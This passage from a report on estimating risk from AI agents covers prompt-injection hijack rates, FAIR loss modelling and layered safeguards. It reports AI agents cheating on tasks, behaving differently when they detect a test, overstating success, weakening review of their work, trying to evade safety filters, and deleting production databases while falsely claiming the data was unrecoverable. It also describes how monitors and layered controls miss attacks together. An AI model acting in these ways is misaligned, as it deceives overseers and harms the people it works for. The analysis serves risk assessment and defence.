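The figure of 1 hostile email in 10,000 is therefore an assumption, but the company can check it against its own mail. If it examines a random sample of 10,000 old emails and finds no injections, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. That would be 150 hostile emails a year, three times the number in the example. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take a sample of 30,000 emails with no injections. Injected instructions may be invisible on screen, so the company needs software that inspects the raw messages. It also has to correct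 for injections the software misses. If a search of the whole year's mail finds 25 injections, and the search catches about half of them in tests, the best estimate is 50.

Old mail may still be a poor guide to how often attackers will target the agent. They have little reason to email it instructions until it starts answering mail. A single campaign could also send hundreds of hostile emails in a week to a company that had never received any.

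For these reasons the company should give its estimate as a range. Suppose the estimate of 50 hostile emails a year could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and the success rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 6 per cent. The rate of hijacks then ranges from one in 30 years to nine a year. The true rate is more likely to be near the middle, because each end requires both estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the decision to deploy would change within this range, the company has good reason to pay for more testing first.

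### Misconduct without an attacker

The same kind of calculation works for agents that misbehave on their own. The inputs are the number of situations in which the agent could break a rule to get its task done and the share of those in which it does.

Most published tests measure only that share. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks that invite cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next-lowest rate, cheated in about 30 per cent. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two tasks, and its rate on almost all the others was close to zero.

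A threefold difference is large enough to influence which model a company buys, but the rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the testers built each task around a temptation. Multiplying 10 per cent by 500,000 emails a year would predict 50,000 acts of cheating, which is implausibly many for an agent that mostly looks up parcels. The company would first have to count how often the agent meets an obstacle it could get past by breaking a rule. If the agent met 100 such obstacles a year and broke a rule at 3 per cent of them, it would commit about three violations a year.

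Records of real use avoid this difficulty. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 and its earlier versions in internal use and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses from the model). If the support agent needed one completion per email and behaved the same way, it would make fewer than 50 attempts a year. An agent that looks up a record before replying needs at least two completions, so the upper limit would be higher. Some attempts would fail, as at least one did at Anthropic.

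Rates in real use vary widely between workplaces. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 sessions of people working with coding agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. A language model judged each session for two kinds of misconduct, and counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. Of the public sessions, 1.9 per cent contained a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission, and 1.8 per cent contained one of an agent overstating its success. In Transluce's sessions, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent.

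That gap is a reason not to borrow another organisation's rate, even for the same type of work. It may come from differences in the tasks, the models or how people supervised them. Zhang cautions that the models ran on different, non-random parts of the data, so the study can't rank them. The study's categories also have little to do with customer email, where the main concern is a simple mistake such as sending one customer's record to another.

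The company can measure mistakes of that kind in a pilot in which staff check every reply before it goes out. To show that the agent sends the wrong record less than once in 10,000 replies, staff would have to check 30,000 replies without finding an error, by the rule of three. That is about three weeks of mail, and the agent could then send almost 50 wrong records a year without exceeding that rate. To show that it sends fewer than one a year, staff would have to check 1.5 million replies, or three years of mail, again without an error. Testing can therefore rule out frequent mistakes but hardly rare ones, so for rare mistakes the company has to rely on limiting what the agent can open and send. The example's rate of one incident a year covers only hijacks, so any losses from mistakes would be additional.

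### Models that recognise a test

Models also often detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of behavioural tests. If a model behaves differently in tests, its measured rate of misconduct will not match its rate once the company deploys it.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think they are being observed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers suppress a model's awareness of a test and decreases when they induce it. In a small experiment, peralice added one line to a task that invited cheating, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2, a recent model, took a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, but for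 Fable 5.1 it barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them in the opposite direction.

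These findings are more consistent than they first appear. The line that peralice added made clear both that this was a test and that the test was about behaviour, which gave the model a fair idea of what the testers wanted. The purpose a model attributes to a test seems to be what matters. If so, no standard correction exists, and a company can't simply double a measured rate to be safe.

Developers don't yet supply the information that would settle the matter for a particular model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but gives almost no estimate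 of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because a buyer needs that estimate to interpret any rate of misconduct measured in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

The best remedy is to make the test as much like real work as possible. OpenAI tried a version of this with roughly 100,000 conversations from a public collection. It had five of its models write a new final reply to each, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its best estimates from actual use. One of its concerns was that old public conversations might not bring out the failures that occur in current private ones. The support company has better material, because it can replay last year's customer emails to the agent, using copies of its tools that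 record each action without carrying it out. Real emails give the model fewer signs of a test than invented ones, and they contain the duplicate names and muddled requests that lead to ordinary mistakes.

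## Estimating the cost of an incident and the yearly loss

To make use of an estimate of one hijack a year, the company also needs to know roughly what a hijack costs. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for combining frequency and cost. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst using FAIR estimates how often a particular kind of loss will happen and what it will cost, and states how uncertain both figures are.

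### How FAIR breaks down a loss

The analyst starts with one loss event, such as an outsider's email causing the support agent to disclose customer data. Its frequency is the hijack rate already estimated, which is one a year (50 hostile emails at a 2 per cent success rate). FAIR's term for the success rate is susceptibility.

An analyst can break both factors down further. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers can act and how often they then do. Susceptibility depends on the attackers' skill compared with the strength of the controls, and FAIR rates both as percentiles of the whole population of attackers. Breaking down susceptibility this way adds little for agents, because nobody knows how skilled that population is and a test measures susceptibility directly. The Open Group, a standards consortium that publishes its own version of FAIR, advises analysts to estimate at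 the highest level that good data support and to break a factor down only when that helps.

Cost has two parts. Primary loss follows directly from the event, as when the company pays investigators. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of other people, such as customers who leave or regulators who impose fines, and only some events cause it. This gives:

**average cost = average primary loss + chance of a secondary loss × average secondary loss**

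If every hijack of the support agent cost $75,000 directly, and one in ten also led to claims and fines averaging $4.5 million, the average cost would be $525,000, though nine in ten hijacks would cost only $75,000.

FAIR also lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, reputation, and competitive advantage. The list helps analysts catch less obvious losses, which for an agent include lost productivity. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* identifies the cost of manual work as a main source of loss when a customer-service bot goes offline. The support agent saves about $5,500 a day, so suspending it for two weeks after a hijack would cost about $77,000, not including legal fees.

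A company can overestimate its total expected loss by counting the same loss twice. OWASP publishes a list of ten threats to agents. *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 Into Expected Loss* (2026), by the risk-modelling software vendor Kovrr, warns against giving each threat its own expected loss, because some are ways an incident starts, others are ways it spreads, and others are results. In Kovrr's example of an agent that pays invoices, a poisoned invoice and a stolen password are two paths to the same loss event, an unauthorised payment. The analyst adds the frequencies of the paths but estimates the cost once, based on what the agent's permissions allow.

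### Turning judgement into a range

Nobody at the company has seen the support agent hijacked, so estimators have to base the cost on judgement and outside data. The Open Group asks for a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, with a 5 per cent chance that the value is below the range and a 5 per cent chance that it is above. Estimators begin with absurdly wide limits and narrow them until they start to doubt that the range contains the true value.

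They can then check their confidence with an imaginary bet, an idea The Open Group takes from the writer Douglas Hubbard. The estimator chooses between a bet that pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and a spin of a wheel that has a 90 per cent chance of paying the same amount. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 90 per cent confident in the range and should widen it.

The bet exposes overconfidence, but it doesn't give estimators any more information about the losses. Estimators can practise on questions with known answers, such as the wingspan of an airliner, and learn how often their ranges contain the right answer. They get no such feedback when they estimate the cost of the worst hijack in twenty.

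Suppose the company's estimators settle on a median cost of $100,000 per hijack and a 95th percentile of $2 million. They choose a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. The Open Group suggests it for losses with a fat tail, where extreme amounts are rare but not negligible. The spread of the logarithm is σ = ln(20) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.82, and the average is:

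**mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $525,000**

The same distribution implies that 5 per cent of hijacks cost less than $5,000. If the estimators find that implausible, they should revise their figures.

The shape of the distribution matters as well as the range. If every amount between $5,000 and $2 million were equally likely, the mean would be about $1 million. A PERT distribution, a smooth hump between a fixed minimum and maximum, would have a mean of about $400,000 over the same range if it peaked at $100,000. Neither distribution allows a loss above $2 million. The FAIR Institute does not require a particular distribution, so the analyst needs to give a reason for the choice.

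### The support agent's loss exceedance curve

A Monte Carlo simulation combines frequency and cost by generating thousands of imaginary years. For each year, the computer takes three steps:

1. It draws the number of hijacks at random from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, with an average of one.
2. It draws a cost for each hijack from the lognormal distribution.
3. It adds up the costs.

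The loss exceedance curve shows, for each amount, the share of simulated years in which losses exceed that amount.

This case is simple enough to calculate mostly with a formula. If λ is the expected number of hijacks per year and S is the share that cost more than a given amount, the chance of at least one such hijack in a year is 1 − e^(−λS). For $2 million, that is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9 per cent.

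| Amount | Share of hijacks that cost more | Yearly chance of at least one such hijack |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 39% |
| $500,000 | 19% | 17% |
| $1 million | 10% | 10% |
| $2 million | 5% | 4.9% |
| $5 million | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| $10 million | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The curve for total yearly losses is slightly higher, because losses from several smaller hijacks can add up. The chance of losing more than $2 million in total in a year is between 5 and 6 per cent.

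At one hijack a year, the annual loss expectancy is $525,000, but few years' losses would be close to that. In about half of all years, the company would lose less than $50,000. The 5 per cent of hijacks that cost more than $2 million account for about 57 per cent of the annual loss expectancy. Hijacks that cost more than $10 million would happen about once in 175 years and account for nearly a quarter of the annual loss expectancy.

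The company therefore couldn't check the average against its own experience. Even if the model were exactly right, the average over ten real years would have a standard error of about $870,000, which is larger than the mean it is meant to estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on the 95th percentile, which the estimators know least about. If they had put it at $4 million, the mean would be $1.24 million, and if they had put it at $1 million, the mean would be about $266,000.

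Uncertainty about frequency matters even more. The earlier estimate ranged from one hijack in 30 years to nine a year. Over that range, the annual loss expectancy rises from $17,500 to $4.7 million, and the yearly chance of at least one loss above $2 million rises from 0.2 to 36 per cent. Expected losses would equal the agent's $2 million saving at just under four hijacks a year. The analyst can include this uncertainty by drawing a new hijack rate for each simulated year.

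The simulation also treats hijacks as independent. If they cluster, the average yearly loss stays the same for a given yearly rate of hijacks, but very bad years become more common.

An average can also conceal what the Open Group calls an "unstable" risk, where losses are rare only because few people attempt the attack. The support agent's risk partly fits this description. If attackers sent it 500 hostile emails a year instead of 50, the expected loss would rise tenfold without any change to the agent.

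### Checking a published estimate

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies the method to an imaginary agent that checks a company's vendors. The agent reads public information about each vendor, consults internal records and emails the vendor about any problems. It scans 500 vendors a day, and 0.5 per cent of scans produce a bad message, such as one that reads like blackmail. Each incident costs between $50,000 and $250,000, and the FAIR Institute puts the annual loss expectancy at $6 million to $12 million.

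The arithmetic is wrong. Half a per cent of 500 is 2.5 bad messages a day, but the FAIR Institute gives 2.5 a week.

| Rate of bad messages | Messages per year | Yearly loss at $50,000 each | Yearly loss at $250,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a week, as published | 130 | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |
| 2.5 a day, as the inputs imply | about 912 | $46 million | $228 million |

Correcting the rate multiplies the loss by seven. Even with the weekly rate, the published upper figure of $12 million follows only if the average incident costs about $92,000.

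A yearly loss of $46 million to $228 million from one vendor-checking agent is hard to believe. The more likely fault is the assumption that every bad message costs at least $50,000, since many vendors would ignore an odd email or ask what it meant. FAIR can account for this by counting bad messages separately from loss events. If an incident costs $150,000 on average, the published range corresponds to 40 to 80 incidents a year, or roughly 4 to 9 per cent of the bad messages. That share might be reasonable, but the FAIR Institute doesn't argue for it.

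The estimate of residual risk is weaker still. The FAIR Institute adds human approval of each email, filters and a second model that checks drafts, and concludes that these controls bring the yearly loss below $50,000. That allows for one incident a year at the lowest estimated cost of $50,000, or one every five years at the highest, $250,000. If every bad message that gets out causes a loss, the controls have to stop at least 99.9 per cent of about 912 bad drafts a year at the lower cost, and 99.98 per cent at the higher. Controls that missed one in ten would leave a yearly loss of $4.6 million to $23 million.

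The FAIR Institute says that human approval brings susceptibility "near zero" in the blackmail scenario, but it cites no measurement of how many bad drafts reviewers catch. A company would need to test this claim. The Open Group would probably call the result "fragile", its label for a risk that is low only because a single preventive control works. The claimed return of nearly 150 times the $80,000 spent on controls also uses the top of the loss range. With a loss of $6 million, the return would be about 74 times. Both figures depend on the untested estimate of residual risk.

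The FAIR Institute also puts the chance that a targeted prompt injection succeeds at close to 100 per cent for an unsupervised agent with all three of Meta's properties. This input would greatly change the support agent's estimate, because 50 hostile emails a year would then cause about 50 hijacks, with an expected loss of $26 million. The benchmark rates of 0.2 to 3.1 per cent per attempt don't support such a high figure for a single email, though a persistent attacker could succeed much more often.

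These errors do not invalidate the method. A reader can find them because the inputs are written out, which would be much harder if the estimate were only a rating of "critical".

### Why cost per record misleads

The same article estimates the cost of a data breach by multiplying the number of records by a standard cost per record. For an agent with access to 500,000 personal records, at $150 a record, it estimates a loss of $75 million. This assumes that an attacker takes every record the agent can reach, and that the cost per record is the same however many are taken.

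Neither assumption is safe. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, and IBM warns against applying its cost per record to breaches of millions of records. The FAIR Institute's 500,000 records are more than four times the largest breach in that sample, so the same objection applies to using IBM's figure there. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insight Study 20/20*, based on 56,000 cyber events, found that cost does not rise in proportion to the number of records.

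The method also fails for small breaches. If the support agent sent one customer's record to a stranger, the formula would give a loss of $150, which would barely cover an hour of a lawyer's time. Investigating an incident and deciding whether to notify a regulator cost money however few records are involved. A company that used this method would tend to overestimate the loss from large breaches and underestimate the loss from small ones, which a well-restricted agent is more likely to cause.

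### What breach and claims data leave out

The best-known figure for the cost of a breach comes from IBM's yearly study, which the Ponemon Institute carries out. IBM (2026) reports an average of $4.99 million across 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The United States average is $11.5 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

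If the company used $4.99 million as the cost of one hijack, its annual loss expectancy would be more than twice what the agent saves. In the example's distribution, only about 1.6 per cent of hijacks cost at least that much. Both figures can be right, because IBM's study leaves out very small breaches, such as a hijack that exposes a handful of records. The study also leaves out very large breaches, so it is little help in estimating the largest losses. Since every organisation in it had a breach, it can't be used to estimate how often breaches happen.

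IBM acknowledges other limits in its 2025 report. The sample was not scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and the researchers extrapolated some costs from interviews instead of taking them from accounting records.

In the 2026 study, breaches of AI models, applications or their data made up 21 per cent of the total, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. Baker Donelson lists prompt injection among the most expensive kinds. IBM found that the most common causes were weaknesses in surrounding systems, such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services. This category covers much more than hijacked agents, so its average cost would be a poor estimate of the cost of an incident involving the support agent.

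Insurance claims are closer to what the company needs, because they include many small losses. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019* (2026) describes an analysis of roughly 38,000 American claims with recorded losses. The median loss rose from $61,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, which makes the example's median of $100,000 look reasonable.

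Claims data are incomplete too. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) counts insurable losses that insurers paid or set money aside for, so it omits harm that no policy covers, such as most lost trust. It also omits incidents that cost too little to claim for, which raises the median.

In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7 per cent of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24 per cent from larger companies. The example's 1.6 per cent lies between the two. A lognormal distribution with the same $100,000 median but only 0.7 per cent of losses above $5 million would have a mean of about $360,000, so a smaller company might reasonably use a figure lower than the example's mean of $525,000. For a very large company, the example could greatly understate the chance of a loss above $5 million.

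Anyone using such figures needs to check whether the average is a mean or a typical loss. Cyentia gives average losses of around $200,000 and says that losses can exceed $20 million in 10 per cent of cases. If a tenth of losses exceed $20 million, the mean must be at least $2 million, so the $200,000 must be a typical loss. Multiplying it by the number of incidents expected per year would greatly understate the yearly loss.

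None of these sources covers an agent that makes a mistake with permissions it legitimately holds. The nearest equivalent is a careless employee. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* (2026) summarises a Ponemon study of 354 organisations, in which negligent or mistaken insiders caused 13.8 incidents a year per organisation, costing an average of $747,107 each. *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), from DTEX, the security company that sponsored the study, puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 67 days.

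These numbers don't transfer well to the support agent. The study covers only organisations that had at least one material incident, so it omits organisations that had none and minor slips that nobody counted. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) explains that the overall total also includes outsiders who used stolen passwords. Even after the earlier pilot, there could be almost 50 wrongly sent records a year. At $747,107 each, they would cost about $37 million, which is far too high for delivery addresses sent to the wrong person. The company should analyse these mistakes as a separate loss event and base the cost on the work its own staff would have to do after each one.

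### When agents delete production data

Reports of accidents involving agents show what a loss consists of but rarely give its cost. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin later restored it.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar accident in April 2026. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds while trying to fix a problem in a test environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, describes more than 30 hours of disruption. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, spent a day helping clients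 rebuild reservations from payment records and emails, and contacted lawyers.

That account includes most of FAIR's forms of loss, but Crane gives no total. The final cost was probably much lower than it first seemed, because the hosting company, Railway, recovered the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions through the same route can now be reversed for 48 hours. The same mistake by the same agent could therefore disrupt a company for a few hours or put it out of business, depending on whether someone can undo it.

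Public databases of AI incidents keep incomplete records of such cases. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery or give a cost. The AI Incident Database relies on press articles such as Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). Journalists favour dramatic cases, like the one in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, while companies have little reason to publicise mistakes they have repaired. The databases also don't record how many agents ran without an accident, so a company can use them to identify loss events it had missed but not to estimate how often those events happen.

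FAIR can also leave out harm to customers, because The Open Group counts secondary losses only when they fall on the company doing the analysis. In the PocketOS case, the hours that rental businesses spent rebuilding their bookings would count only if those businesses then left, sued or demanded refunds. Similarly, the $525,000 estimate for the support agent excludes harm that customers suffer from a leak without compensation from the company. A company that wants to protect customers has to add that harm to its estimate or set a separate limit on it.

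## How much risk each layer of control removes

Without added controls, the support agent's expected loss from hijacks is $525,000 a year. A control can lower that figure by making hijacks rarer or less costly.

### Rarer hijacks and cheaper ones

Model training, input filters and human approval make hijacks rarer. Anthropic trains its models on simulated web pages that contain injected instructions and rewards them for refusing to comply. It also runs classifiers that scan untrusted content and flag likely injections. Human approval comes last and lets a person stop a harmful action the agent has proposed. The example's 2 per cent success rate already reflects the model's training, so crediting training as a further reduction would count it twice.

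Other controls, such as narrow permissions, limit the damage. Clinton gives the example of a security team that fears losing its production database and removes the delete action from the agent's tools. A company can also send all outbound traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that connects only to approved destinations and that the agent can't reconfigure. A hijacked agent then can't send stolen data anywhere else. A proxy can also add access credentials to a request after it leaves the agent's environment, so an attacker could still misuse the agent's access during a hijack but couldn't steal the credentials for later use.

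Clinton considers the restriction on outbound traffic the strongest control against prompt injection. It would remove less of the support agent's risk, because that agent has to email outsiders. A list of approved websites wouldn't stop a customer's record from leaving in a reply, so the company would also have to restrict each reply to the customer's address on file.

The two kinds of control affect large losses differently. In the example's distribution, if limits on the agent's access capped the cost of any hijack at $2 million, the average cost would fall 38 per cent, from $525,000 to about $326,000. A filter that stopped 38 per cent of hijacks would reduce the expected loss by the same amount, but it would leave a 3 per cent yearly chance of a hijack that costs more than $2 million.

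### Why enforced limits are easier to credit

A detector stops only some attacks, so a risk estimate needs the share it stops, measured against realistic attacks. The company can test an enforced limit directly, for example by using the agent's account to request another customer's record and checking whether the database refuses. The result doesn't depend on how cleverly an attacker words an email.

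Limits can still fail because of a software bug, a wrong setting or a route nobody considered. Clinton warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may be able to delete a database even without a delete tool. The company should therefore count a limit as reducing risk only on the routes it has checked.

After a model upgrade, the incident-response agent asked a second agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. Nobody had predicted this new behaviour, but the limit on changes to production still worked because a person had to review the fix first. However, the first agent had used a permission it didn't hold itself. An assessor therefore has to include in an agent's blast radius whatever other agents will do at its request. Clinton advises limiting access and actions rather than relying on what the current model seems unable to do.

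Buyers often can't verify a vendor's limits from published material. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents for a security vendor and found public evidence for only 17 per cent of the defences they credited. Isolation of the agent's working environment was among the hardest to verify. They estimate that basic isolation, or sandboxing, cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, but that ratio comes from their scoring formula, not from incident counts, so the support company shouldn't divide its expected loss by it.

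Neelou and colleagues also judged that 38 per cent of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could react. For those actions, monitoring does little to reduce either the frequency of harm or the damage it causes.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that an input filter stops 80 per cent of the hijacks that would otherwise succeed, and that human review of replies stops 90 per cent. Defence in depth combines the two so that a hijack succeeds only if it gets past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth. If the layers fail independently, the answer is a multiplication:

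**1 hijack a year × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year**

That is one hijack in 50 years and an expected loss of $10,500 a year. Independence here means that reviewers catch the hijacks that pass the filter as often as they would catch the others.

If reviewers catch only half of what passes the filter, the rate rises fivefold to 0.1 a year (1 × 0.2 × 0.5), and the expected loss rises to $52,500.

Reviewers can catch only half of the hijacks that get past the filter and still catch 90 per cent overall, if they would also catch every hijack the filter stops. The filter stops 80 per cent of the total, and half of the remaining 20 per cent brings the figure to 90. A test of review on its own would give 90 per cent with or without this overlap. With it, the filter adds nothing, because review alone would also leave 0.1 hijacks a year.

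Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

**chance that both layers fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of hijacks that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is zero if they are independent. With miss rates of 20 and 10 per cent, the chance that both layers miss a hijack is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 0.044, more than double the independent figure. The highest correlation possible with these miss rates is 0.67, which gives 0.1.

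Limiting the damage from a hijack can make up for detectors that tend to miss the same attacks. If narrower access cut the average cost of a hijack by 80%, to $105,000, the expected annual loss at 0.1 hijacks a year would be $10,500, the same as with two independent detectors and the original access.

### Why layers fail together

Engineers often picture layered protections as slices of Swiss cheese. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that an accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up, meaning that every layer fails at once. AI safeguards fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

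One reason is that some attacks are harder than others for every layer to catch. Suppose that 80 per cent of hijacks are crude and 20 per cent are skilled. The filter misses 5 per cent of the crude ones and 80 per cent of the skilled ones, while reviewers miss 2.5 and 40 per cent. Their overall miss rates are still 20 and 10 per cent. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, 6.5 per cent of hijacks get past both, nearly all of them skilled. That is more than three times the 2 per cent obtained by multiplying the overall miss rates.

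Alotaibi and Ahmed found this pattern in tests of seven safeguards on two small chat models. The attacks were jailbreaks, attempts to make a model produce content it should refuse, so the results apply only loosely to agents. For six of the safeguards on the main model, differences in difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of the correlation between failures. On the second model they accounted for 34 per cent.

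Layers built on similar models can also share blind spots. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested controls that inspect an agent's proposed action before it happens. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of which the controls should have blocked. One control was a set of 174 fixed rules that match text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of controls | Harmful actions each missed | Both miss, if independent | Both missed, as measured |
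|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang also expresses each combination as the number of independent layers that would miss as much. On a stricter count of misses, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, all four judges to only 1.65, and the rules plus one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek counted as 1.26 layers. If the support agent's two controls were AI detectors with miss rates of 20 and 10 per cent, and together were equivalent to 1.3 layers, they would leave about 0.08 hijacks a year, compared with 0.02 if they were independent.

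Fixed rules missed 53 per cent of the harmful actions in a set that covered cloud services and other areas for which nobody had written rules. On another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and when rules and judges were paired, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang stresses that the study didn't establish independence. It also didn't include a human reviewer or an attacker who adapted to the controls.

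The results support choosing layers that work in different ways. If the support company already has an AI filter, it would probably gain more from ordinary software that checks that the recipient owns the record than from a second AI filter. Reviewers could also use information the filter doesn't receive, for example to check whether the facts in a draft come from the right customer's account.

Layers can also fail together because attackers adapt, looking for an attack that gets past every layer at once. Defences that looked strong against known attacks have repeatedly failed when researchers tailored attacks to them. The same defence can also perform very differently against different attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's strongest safeguard let through 3 per cent of attacks from one automated method and 19 per cent from another that made far fewer attempts. The filter's 80 per cent in the example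 therefore holds only for attacks like those in the test that produced it.

### Results with and without safeguards

Developers now publish some direct comparisons. The figures below come from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 and its July card for Opus 5. All are for models using extended reasoning.

| Model and test | Successful attempts without safeguards | With safeguards | Share of successes removed |
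|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 54% |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% |

The largest fall was for Opus 4.8 in web browsing, from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent. The share of browsing scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded also fell, from 62.8 to 3.9 per cent. But in computer use, Anthropic found no significant change in the share of scenarios that an attacker could break in 200 attempts.

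No single percentage describes how much risk safeguards remove. Removing 98 per cent of the support agent's hijacks would cut the rate from one a year to about 0.016, while removing 28 per cent would cut it only to 0.72, which is 45 times higher. The company has no good reason to apply the browsing result, rather than any of the others, to its customer email.

Adding safeguards can change which model resists attacks better. In the same browsing test, 5.9 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview on its own, far fewer than against Opus 4.8. With safeguards, 2.4 per cent succeeded against Mythos Preview and 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. The testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on the other models, so Anthropic warns that the results may miss weaknesses specific to those models. Attacks adapted to both Opus 4.8 and its safeguards might succeed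 more often.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, doubts that safeguards make up for Opus 4.8 being less robust than Opus 4.7, because they are a patch applied at deployment. The figures support this for coding and computer use, where Opus 4.8 remained easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 when both had safeguards. In browsing, Opus 4.8 was harder to hijack even without safeguards, with 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeding, compared with 40.0 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic includes these safeguards in most of its own agent products, but because they are added at deployment, a company that builds an agent on the bare model has to check whether it gets them too.

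Safeguards can differ widely in how much risk they remove. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension with Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The original safeguards had cut the success rate by only about a twentieth.

Anthropic's strongest setting for browsing combines detectors that inspect incoming content with a classifier that inspects outgoing actions, and Anthropic describes the two layers as failing independently. The combination clearly worked well on the attacks tested, with one attempt in 1,290 succeeding against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. These results don't establish independence, because an attack has to defeat both layers however much their failures overlap. Establishing it would require results for each layer alone as well as for both. Inspecting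 different things at different points probably does reduce the overlap, but a buyer shouldn't multiply the layers' miss rates based only on Anthropic's description.

### Testing the whole stack

The most reliable way to measure a set of controls, or stack, is to attack it as the company will run it. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with six of their safeguards on the main model. They tested each safeguard alone and predicted that 47 per cent of attacks would get through the stack, because all six had failed on that share of the harmful requests. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57.3 per cent succeeded. The prediction accounted for safeguards failing on the same requests, but not for the way the layers affected one another. The best single safeguard let through 64.7 per cent on its own, so adding the other five removed only about 7 percentage points.

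For the support agent, testers could collect 100 distinct attacks that succeed without any added controls. They would then run every attack with the filter alone, with review alone and with both, using made-up customers and without sending any replies. The expected results for the invented controls are as follows.

| Controls in place | Successful attacks if failures are independent | Successful attacks if overlap is complete |
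|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Filter only | 20 | 20 |
| Review only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 10 |

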